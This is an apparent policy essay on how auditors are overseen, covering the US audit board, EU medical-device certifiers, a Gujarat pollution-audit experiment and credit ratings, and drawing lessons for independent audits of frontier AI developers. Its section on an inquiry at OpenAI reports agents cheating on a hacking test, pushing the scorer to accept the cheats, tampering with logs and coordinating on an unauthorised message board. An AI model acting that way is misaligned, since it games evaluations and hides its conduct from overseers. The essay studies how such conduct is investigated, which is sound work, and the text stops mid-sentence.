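Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron was hiding debts in partnerships that its finance chief ran, and Andersen approved the accounts. Deloitte finished a peer review of Andersen around the time Enron went bankrupt, in December 2001, and gave the firm a clean opinion. Andersen's staff had meanwhile shredded Enron papers. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, too late to save the firm. WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted in June 2002 that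 it had hidden $3.8 billion of costs, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously a few weeks later.

### The oversight board

The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (the Board), which Brundage and colleagues take as their model for AI. In form it is a private non-profit corporation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its five members and must approve its rules and budget. The Act gave the Board four powers and an income:

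- No firm may audit a company listed in the United States without registering with the Board.
- The Board writes the auditing standards for listed companies, which the AICPA used to do.
- It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and other firms that audit listed companies at least every three years.
- It can fine firms and individuals, bar people from auditing listed companies, and revoke a firm's registration.
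- Listed companies pay a levy in proportion to their market value, whatever the Board finds.

Inspectors choose some audits at random but choose more of them because they look risky. They read the auditor's working papers and question the staff who did the work. If an auditor accepted a bank's estimate of its bad loans without testing the bank's assumptions, inspectors would record a deficiency even if the estimate later proved right, because the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. The firm then has 30 days to contest a draft report. The Board publishes more than 150 of these reports a year, but it keeps criticisms of a firm's overall quality controls secret if the firm corrects the faults within 12 months.

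Companies still choose and pay their auditors, although the Act made independent directors responsible for this and barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients. Supervision on this scale also needs more people than Stein and colleagues' estimate of fewer than 30 public staff for company accounts suggests. That estimate can't include the Board, which employs several hundred.

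### Whether inspection improved audits

Anantharaman (2012), in *Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation*, compared firms' peer reviews with the Board's later reports on the same firms. Firms that chose their own reviewers, or chose reviewers with whom they probably had earlier ties, tended to receive peer reviews more favourable than their Board reports. The two were never likely to match exactly, because peer reviewers judged a firm's whole system while the Board's inspectors list faults in particular audits. But that difference applied to every firm, so it does not explain why these firms did especially well under peer review.

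*PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* tested the Board's inspection reports and peer review opinions against four indicators of audit quality: accounting adjustments that looked unusual, accounts that companies later had to correct, profits that only just met analysts' forecasts, and how readily the auditor warned that a client might fail. The Board's reports distinguished better auditors from worse ones, but the study found no evidence that peer review opinions did.

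Yet Hilary and Lennox (2005) found that audit firms gained clients after a clean peer review opinion and lost them after a modified or adverse one. If both studies are right, clients were rewarding an approval that carried little information about quality. Even if customers and insurers do reward accredited AI developers, that would not be evidence that the accreditor was judging well.

Peer review had some value, since the Board used the resulting reports to decide which weak firms to inspect first, according to Lennox and Pittman (2010). They also found that clients took little notice of the Board's own reports, which give no overall grade. The Board therefore probably affected audits more through what inspectors made firms do than through clients choosing better auditors.

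The best evidence for that comes from abroad. Foreign companies listed in the United States often use auditors in their home countries, and some governments refused to let the Board inspect those auditors. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the Board could inspect with auditors it could not. Those it could inspect more often warned that a client might not survive, reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and had clients whose accounts showed less sign of manipulated profits. The benefit appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits, but this is a less likely explanation because the two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began.

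China was the most important country to refuse the Board's inspections. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges unless the Board gained access, and in 2022 Beijing let the Board's inspectors in. They examined eight audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm and found serious deficiencies in seven. Eight audits is a very small sample, and first inspections often go badly, but the Board would not have seen any of those files without the threat of delisting.

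DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that after inspectors faulted a firm's audits of clients' financial controls, the firm issued more adverse opinions on those controls, especially to clients whose accounts were wrong. It also charged higher fees, so clients paid for part of the improvement. DeFond and Lennox warn that inspectors do not choose audits at random, so fixing the faults they find may not improve the rest of a firm's work. A firm may also resist costly fixes for fear that clients will dismiss it.

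Inspections began at different times for different companies, depending on their financial year and their auditor. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) used these differences in timing in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* and found that share prices responded more strongly to surprises in a company's profits once its auditor came under inspection. This suggests that investors trusted the figures more, but it is not evidence that the figures were more accurate.

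### The Board in late 2026

The Board's critics say that it exercises government power without the safeguards that bind government. In *NCLA Seeks to Stop Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's Unlawful Prosecutions* (2025), the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group that represents accountants facing discipline, accuses the Board of "secret prosecutions" that threaten their livelihoods. The law does keep the Board's disciplinary hearings confidential until they end. One accountant's lawsuit challenged the Board's funding, the appointment of its officers, their protection from dismissal, and how it judges cases, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). The Trump administration's Justice Department defended the Board, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump DOJ Defends Audit Board That Survived GOP Elimination Bid* (2025). On 30 September 2026 a federal district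 court ruled for the Board, according to Plotnick's *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* (2026).

Other critics doubt that the Board has done enough. Williams (2021) argues in *The Alchemy of Effective Auditor Regulation* that the audit profession has repeatedly failed investors despite having many overseers, including the Board. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the Board to strengthen its standards, inspections and enforcement, and Christina Ho, a recent member, called for structural reforms.

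Politicians have weakened the Board more than the courts have. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that its members had too much protection from dismissal, which left the SEC free to remove them at will. This partly answers the complaint about accountability, but it also lets each new administration reshape the Board. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the Board, but the Senate dropped the proposal. The SEC has since replaced all but one member. It also halved members' salaries and cut the enforcement unit's budget by 15 per cent, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Targets Auditing Bad Actors With New Enforcement Team* (2026).

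The Board's enforcement fell quickly after its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025. It completed 28 auditing cases that year before she left and five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). Penalties in all 33 cases totalled $17.6 million, of which $17.3 million came before her departure.

The Board's plan for 2026 to 2030 concentrates enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026). This makes some sense for accounts, where bad audits often cost investors money within a few years, but it would be a poor rule for AI auditors because catastrophes are so rare.

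The inspection results themselves are now in dispute. Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of American stock market value. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) gives the share of their inspected audits with serious deficiencies:

| Year of inspection | Big Four together | Ernst & Young |
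|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

If the earlier improvement had continued, the Big Four's rate in 2025 would have been between 14 and 17 per cent. The article puts the odds that the fall from 2024 was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. That calculation treats the inspected audits as random samples, but the Board picks many of them because they are risky, so a change in selection could also have lowered the rate. The article suggests that the new members or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but says this is speculation because the law keeps the process secret. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2026), the Board's staff reported in October that audits had kept improving at a broad range of firms.

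Outsiders cannot tell whether the auditors improved or their supervisor became more lenient. A measure that the Board doesn't control would help, such as how many companies later correct their accounts, but those corrections can take years to appear.

The Board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, plans to have inspectors spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' systems of quality control, Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. In June 2026 the Board also proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate those systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. A good system should prevent many bad audits, and reviewing it takes less work than reading files. But the Board could repeat the mistake CMS made when it scored hospital accreditors on their paperwork.

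### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

In the United States, a federal agency decides whether a high-risk medical device may go on sale. The EU leaves most of that decision to private notified bodies, which member states designate and supervise. A manufacturer hires a notified body to assess its device and factory. It needs the body's certificate to use the CE mark, and it may not sell the device without that mark (National Law Review, *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*). Because the manufacturer can hire a notified body from any member state, a lenient authority in one country could put patients in all of them at risk. In 2012, reporters for two British publications invented a hip implant with a dangerous design and found notified bodies willing to consider approving it.

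Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. Under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, TÜV had to examine the design file, approve the company's quality system and visit periodically to check that the system still worked. PIP's file described a medical-grade silicone gel, but the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before TÜV arrived. TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 without discovering the fraud.

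French officials discovered it in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons reported ruptured implants. By then several hundred thousand women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison in 2013.

PIP had become insolvent, so Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it was not buying enough of the approved gel. The European Court of Justice (2017) ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. This favoured TÜV, since an assessor that never looks at invoices is unlikely to come across such evidence.

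The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left national courts to decide whether a patient could sue one (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) overstated the ruling by reporting it as a finding that TÜV was not responsible. National courts had already disagreed about how far certifiers' duties extended (van Leeuwen, 2017, *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance*). Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris held that TÜV had been negligent, so whether a woman could recover money from the certifier depended on where she sued.

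### Stricter supervision and the queue for certificates

The EU adopted a stricter regulation on medical devices in April 2017. It dealt directly with the failures at PIP:

- Every notified body had to win its designation again, after an assessment by its national authority together with experts from the European Commission and other states.
- National authorities must reassess each body every year and review a sample of its files on manufacturers.
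- Notified bodies must visit factories unannounced at least once every five years, and test samples of the devices.
- Authorities can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation.

The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 in the early 2010s to below 60 as authorities began joint inspections after the PIP scandal. Only about 20 had been designated under the new regulation when it took effect in May 2021. The first was BSI, which hopes to become a notified body for AI. Britain's departure from the EU caused some of the fall, but most of it came from bodies that had lost their designation, had given it up or were still waiting for a decision.

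The remaining notified bodies could not keep up. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications under the new rules and received about 2,000 certificates. Even if the bodies had issued all of those since May 2021, they averaged fewer than 120 a month. At that pace, the other 6,100 applications would have taken more than four years. Some manufacturers withdrew specialised products, including devices for children with heart defects, because new certificates would cost more than the products earned.

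In 2023 legislators let many devices with old certificates stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028. This extended by several years some of the lax PIP-era approvals that the new regulation was meant to replace. The number of notified bodies has since recovered to about 50, but in December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, partly by ending the five-year limit on certificates. There is plenty of evidence of the delays, but no study on the scale of Lamoreaux's has shown that the new regulation made devices safer.

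### Files, fines and removal

| Power over the checkers | US accounting board | EU authorities since the 2017 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading their files** | A sample, every year or at least every three years | A sample, in yearly reassessments |
| **Publishing findings** | A report on each inspection, with some faults held back | A public list of designated bodies, but no comparable reports |
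| **Fines** | Yes, on firms and individuals | Depends on national law |
| **Removal** | Yes, but never of a Big Four firm | Yes, and many bodies lost or gave up their status |

The best evidence is for access to the auditors' files, and it comes from studies by Lamoreaux and by DeFond and Lennox. If an authority had reviewed TÜV's file on PIP, it might have noticed that the file contained no invoices or tests of finished implants, though the directive required neither.

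Inspections of audit files depend on firms not knowing in advance which files will be chosen. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Board planned to inspect, with help from former Board staff it had hired and a Board employee who hoped to join the firm. KPMG staff then reworked some of the files. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million for this and for cheating on training exams. A state that vets AI auditors would recruit from the same few employers as the auditors do, so it would have to guard its inspection lists at least as carefully as the Board must.

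Fines seem to matter less for large firms. The Big Four earn well over $50 billion a year in the United States, and the Board's auditing penalties against all firms in 2025 came to less than 0.04 per cent of that. Barring an individual auditor is probably a stronger deterrent, because the firm cannot take on that penalty for them.

Regulators can remove small audit bodies, but removal becomes harder as the market concentrates. In November 2026 the Board revoked more registrations at once than ever before, according to CPA Practice Advisor. But Andersen's collapse left only four very large firms, and removing another would leave many multinational companies struggling to find an auditor. California's power to suspend an IVO would have the same weakness if the state designated only a few. If four IVOs could each audit two developers a year and eight developers needed audits, suspending one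 IVO would leave two developers without an auditor, unless the others could take on more work or the state let the suspended body finish its current audits.

The EU gave its notified bodies four years to meet the stricter rules, including an extra year because of the pandemic, and that was still too short. California will have only eight months to designate IVOs before the first compulsory audits begin in Illinois.

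## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Accounting firms and notified bodies work under public supervision, but the companies they check still choose and pay them. Hospital accreditors have the same arrangement, as will California's IVOs, and a private accreditor for frontier AI probably would too. Government recognition determines who may sell audits, but auditors still depend on the companies they audit for business and so have a reason to please them.

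Suppose an evaluator earns a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. At 8 per cent interest, those profits are worth about $4 million today. The evaluator then finds a serious weakness in the developer's safeguards, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer would hire somebody else after a blunt report. A blunt report would therefore cost the evaluator about $2 million on average.

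If the evaluator softens the report, there might be a 2 per cent chance that the weakness causes an accident, that investigators trace it to the audit, and that a $20 million fine follows eight years later. That fine is worth about $10.8 million today, so its expected cost is about $216,000. An honest report costs the evaluator about nine times as much.

Penalties alone would reverse this only if the fine exceeded $185 million, which no specialist evaluator could pay. But if the developer could not replace the evaluator, the $2 million loss would disappear, and even the $20 million fine would be enough to make honesty more profitable.

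Few auditors would do this sum or knowingly sign a false report. The pressure more often affects small decisions, such as how many days to spend on a test or whether an ambiguous result counts as a failure. Max Bazerman, who studies negotiation and decision-making, and his colleagues have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, better financial incentives might achieve little. Four economists tested new incentives on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

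### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired a private audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. On paper the rules were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

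Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave them little more than a formal review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second. The new system had four parts:

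- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
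- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at some plants audited under the old system, without telling the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in their smoke, but 59 per cent of the colleges' readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious, compared with only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that the plant complied.

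The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme. This is also encouraging given Bazerman's argument, although the experiment mostly prevented auditors and plants from forming close relationships and did not test whether auditors can be honest within them.

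The researchers then found that, about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

This pattern matches how the regulator punished polluters. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour where a severe penalty was likely. Under the White House Accord, an honest report goes to a committee of the developer's own board, and no legal penalty follows if the committee does nothing.

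### Why the four parts are hard to separate

Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each part contributed, because they had too few plants to test them one at a time. They also doubted that the parts would work alone:

- Without re-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, or pass some of the money back to the plant.
- Without assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win clients, even if officials re-checked some of the work.
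- Without a set fee, an assigned auditor might not receive enough to pay for the measurements.

The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker, because neither of the available comparisons was randomised. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year but jumped at the start of the second, just as auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Audit firms that had recently been re-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised those reports might be checked too. The accuracy bonus and the re-checks therefore probably both helped.

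Gujarat's regulator approved random allocation, a preset fee and re-checks for the whole scheme in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the software that now assigns auditors, so that neither auditors nor officials choose who audits which plant. Plants again pay for their own audits, but they cannot choose the auditor or negotiate the fixed fee. The experiment did not test this version, and its designers warned that results might weaken over time if re-checkers began to collude with auditors.

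The study's lesson applies only in part to frontier AI. A second visitor can check within days whether a pollution reading is correct, but many findings about an AI developer are matters of judgement. The plants were also small and numerous, and the fee attracted more auditors than the trial needed, whereas few organisations can evaluate a frontier model.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay a debt. In 1975 the SEC began to let brokerage firms hold less capital against bonds with high grades from "nationally recognized" agencies, and other financial regulators adopted similar rules. A high grade therefore had legal value whether or not investors believed it. For three decades the SEC recognised agencies by letter, without formal criteria. A 2006 law created a registration system but barred the SEC from regulating the agencies'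 methods or the content of their ratings.

Until about 1970, investors paid for bond ratings by subscription. The agencies then began to charge the issuers, the companies and banks that sell the bonds, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. By the 2000s, a bank selling mortgage securities could show a deal to several agencies, learn how each would probably grade it, and hire the most generous, a practice called ratings shopping.

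The best evidence that the source of payment affects ratings comes from two agencies that began charging bond issuers at different times. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same corporate bonds in the 1970s. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, its ratings were on average lower than Moody's. After it switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated among bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit.

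Changes in the economy do not easily explain this result, because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout. The higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong, since Standard & Poor's might have been too strict before. A study by John Griffin and Dragon Tang that Duflo and colleagues cite gives more direct evidence on accuracy. It found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than its client-facing team, and that the gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

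In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit-rating agencies to charge issuers up front, which made it harder for an issuer to hold back the fee until it saw a rating it liked. Issuers still chose the agency. In 2010 Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed an amendment to the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill under which a board overseen by the SEC would have picked the agency to give each new mortgage-backed or similar security its first rating.

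The Senate passed the amendment by 64 votes to 35, but negotiators for the two chambers replaced it with a study. The final law told the SEC to set up an assignment system unless it found a better alternative. The SEC reported in December 2012 without endorsing assignment and held a public meeting in 2013. It never created the board, and the compromise let it avoid doing so without rejecting the plan. Opponents had argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, that investors might mistake an assigned rating for the government's own opinion, and that the board would struggle to judge agencies because bonds take years to fail. The agencies also lobbied against the plan.

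The last of those objections applies strongly to AI, since catastrophes are rarer than bond defaults. But it applies equally to letting developers choose, because they cannot judge an auditor's quality from rare disasters either, though they can easily judge whether an auditor is lenient.

### How AI evaluators are funded

METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, according to CNBC (2026), so the inquiry avoided the usual conflict of interest in one respect. METR sent two employees and a contractor to examine OpenAI's agents. It says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its money comes from charitable foundations, individual donors and Britain's AI Security Institute, with a small part from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. It can no longer accept gifts from employees of frontier developers. Its founder,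 writing as elizabethbarnes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, had earlier said that METR was open to such gifts if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

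According to The Next Web, OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of free computing credits for the inquiry, which took six days instead of the planned two. Credits on this scale can be hard to track. METR (2026) disclosed that an intruder had stolen a password-like key and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks, which a developer had also given it for free. METR did not notice, partly because its staff were used to running very large evaluations. A rule that makes evaluators disclose only their fees would not cover free credits.

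METR could have afforded the inquiry's credits, which were worth less than 1 per cent of its new commitments, but it could not have bought the agents' messages or access to unreleased models anywhere else. Rif Saurous, who works at an organisation that charges developers nothing, has remarked on the "soft pressure" on evaluators. An evaluator can face such pressure even if it takes no fee, because it wants the developer to allow it back.

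Other organisations do take developers' money. Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture for staff from its AI business, Faculty, to work inside Anthropic and test Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic defended paying directly because the work was urgent, but said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models perform industry tasks, has grown from eight employees to roughly 30 this year and raised $40 million from investors, who will presumably expect it to find paying customers.

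Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that evaluators who depend on developers for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff" without government oversight. Credit rating agencies did this even though they had government recognition. Recognition is a safeguard only if the recognising authority examines auditors' work and can act on what it finds.

SB 813's ban on payment tied to results would not help the evaluator in the example at the start of this section, because its $2 million loss comes from future contracts. The bill text on GovBuddy also requires the state agency to consider whether an auditor keeps its financial relationships from affecting its judgement. The agency could use that clause to cover free credits and to ask what share of an applicant's income comes from each developer.

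### Other ways to pay and appoint auditors

Governments or industry bodies could change who pays, who chooses, or both.

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Compulsory levy on developers** | A developer cannot withhold the money | Legislators may cut the levy or spend it on something else |
| **Voluntary pool** | No developer pays its own auditor directly | A large contributor can threaten to leave |
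| **Assignment by a public body** | A developer cannot shop for leniency | Auditors have less reason to improve, and few evaluators are qualified |
| **Compulsory rotation** | Each client is worth less to the auditor | Every new auditor has to learn the developer's systems |
| **Philanthropy** | The evaluator needs no fees | Donors can lose interest, and the evaluator still needs access |

A levy could easily raise enough money. At a rate of 0.05 per cent, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would pay $10 million, nearly three-quarters of METR's total contributions in 2024. The political risk is that a levy meant for audits could end up paying for something else. The surcharge on audit fees that Governor Newsom's advisers suggested would fund public computing.

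A voluntary pool is quicker to set up because it needs no statute, but its contributors keep some power over the evaluator. If three developers each paid a third of the evaluator's budget, one unhappy developer could cut its income by a third. In 2000 the AICPA's section for auditors of listed companies used its control of funding against the profession's own oversight panel.

Rotation is a weaker safeguard than it appears. If a three-year limit left the evaluator in the example with only two more years of profit to lose, a blunt report would still cost it about $890,000 on average, four times the expected penalty for softening the report. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors were inventing their readings. Rotation can even give a developer a regular opportunity to look for a friendlier auditor. In 2002, three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of compulsory rotation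 of company auditors in the United States, but Congress did not adopt it.

Donations let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in without taking a fee from OpenAI, although OpenAI supplied the computing credits. With donor funding, however, charities pay part of the cost of checking some of the world's richest companies, and donors decide which risks evaluators study. METR's income jumped while AI agents were in the news and could fall as quickly when they are not.

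Assigning auditors to developers is the most direct response to auditor shopping, but it requires enough independent evaluators to choose from. Suppose eight were competent to audit frontier developers. If one developer had hired two of them as advisers, bought software from a third and lost several staff to a fourth, only four could fairly audit it. A developer could also disqualify evaluators it feared by buying small services from them. The assigning authority would therefore need a rule that a developer cannot disqualify an auditor through contracts signed after the auditor joined the list.

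Better pay would eventually increase the supply of auditors. METR's founder has said that its recruitment depends partly on fundraising because AI companies' salaries are rising so fast. The Gujarat trial had more applicants than work partly because it paid near the top of the market. A fee set by a public authority would also have to be near the top of the market to attract engineers who could otherwise work at a frontier developer.

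Assigning auditors would also end the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark rely on to improve tests, an objection Scholl also raises. Gujarat's second year suggests a partial answer, since assigned auditors there competed on accuracy. An AI authority could re-test some findings and give better work or higher fees to evaluators whose results were confirmed. This would suit questions with definite answers, such as whether a model can escape from a particular test environment, but would be a much less reliable way to reward auditors for judging whether a company's managers take warnings seriously.

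Frontier developers are much harder to understand than textile plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year when learning about a client takes a lot of work. A single term of three or four years that the developer could not end early or renew would give the auditor time to learn, without an incentive to please the developer to win another contract. The auditor's staff might still hope for jobs at the developer, so the contract would need to make them wait before taking one.

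SAFA could adopt this arrangement without a new law by collecting fees from its members and assigning their auditors. Its members would then have to accept unwanted auditors assigned by a body they could defund. In California, a public authority could make such assignments binding, but only if the legislature first made audits compulsory. Otherwise, a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could decline the audit.

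## What AI evaluators may see and publish

Changing who pays an auditor does not give the auditor more access. California's SB 813 gives auditors no right to see a developer's records, so American developers mostly decide by contract what each evaluator may inspect. Under these contracts, evaluators have studied unreleased models and internal monitoring systems this year. But the developer still decides what to withhold from evaluators and, to varying degrees, what they may publish.

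### Four levels of assurance

An audit proves less when the auditor has to take more of the evidence on trust. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on this basis, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the findings cover | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Mostly information from the developer | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
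| **AAL-2** | More non-public evidence, less of the developer's word | Risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| **AAL-3** | Few assumptions | The company's relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| **AAL-4** | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception | The same range as AAL-3 | Not yet feasible |

The levels matter most when a developer is dishonest. For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring system covers every AI agent running inside the company. An AAL-1 auditor could test the system on logs the developer supplied, but would probably not discover agents the developer had left out. At AAL-2 the auditor might compare the logs with staff interviews and records of computing use, which would make an omission harder to hide. At AAL-4 the auditor would have to establish that the company had no unlogged agents.

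Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see more without exposing trade secrets. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools could also summarise material the developer cannot share directly, though the auditor would have to trust the summary.

Evaluators need enough time as well as access. miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because its experiments would have taken too long. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire when their assumptions stop being true, and want fresh reviews after new releases and serious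 incidents.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. At OpenAI's offices, they examined internal records of the incident, and OpenAI invited them back twice, extending the visit to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

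The team published its report on 26 August. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had already disclosed the attack, but the inquiry gave the public an outside account of how the agents had co-operated.

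OpenAI dated the incident to 7–13 July, but the investigators' report covers events from 26 June. The start date matters because a company under investigation can leave out early warning signs by choosing a late one.

The team could hardly have read the agents' 70,000 messages without using AI. If all three had done nothing but read for eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had about seven seconds per message. They acknowledged in their report that the AI agents they relied on had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt said later that these agents' analyses often missed important details or were wrong.

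*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) opens by stating that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR had made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

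A second exercise at OpenAI had weaker terms. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested the company's system for monitoring its own agents. They could talk to some technical staff and read internal code and documents on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently reveal that it had done so.

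Every favourable report is less credible if evaluators cannot say when redactions affected their conclusions. If, for example, 30 of 100 audits found a serious fault and developers could redact it from 15 of the reports, readers would see 85 reports that mention no serious fault, and 15 of those (about 18 per cent) would have had one redacted. Letting evaluators say so would allow readers to tell those 15 from the rest without learning any secrets. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

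### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to admitting them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then promised evaluators there "employee-like access".

The companies wanted more control than these promises suggested. Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It announced three tiers of access that month:

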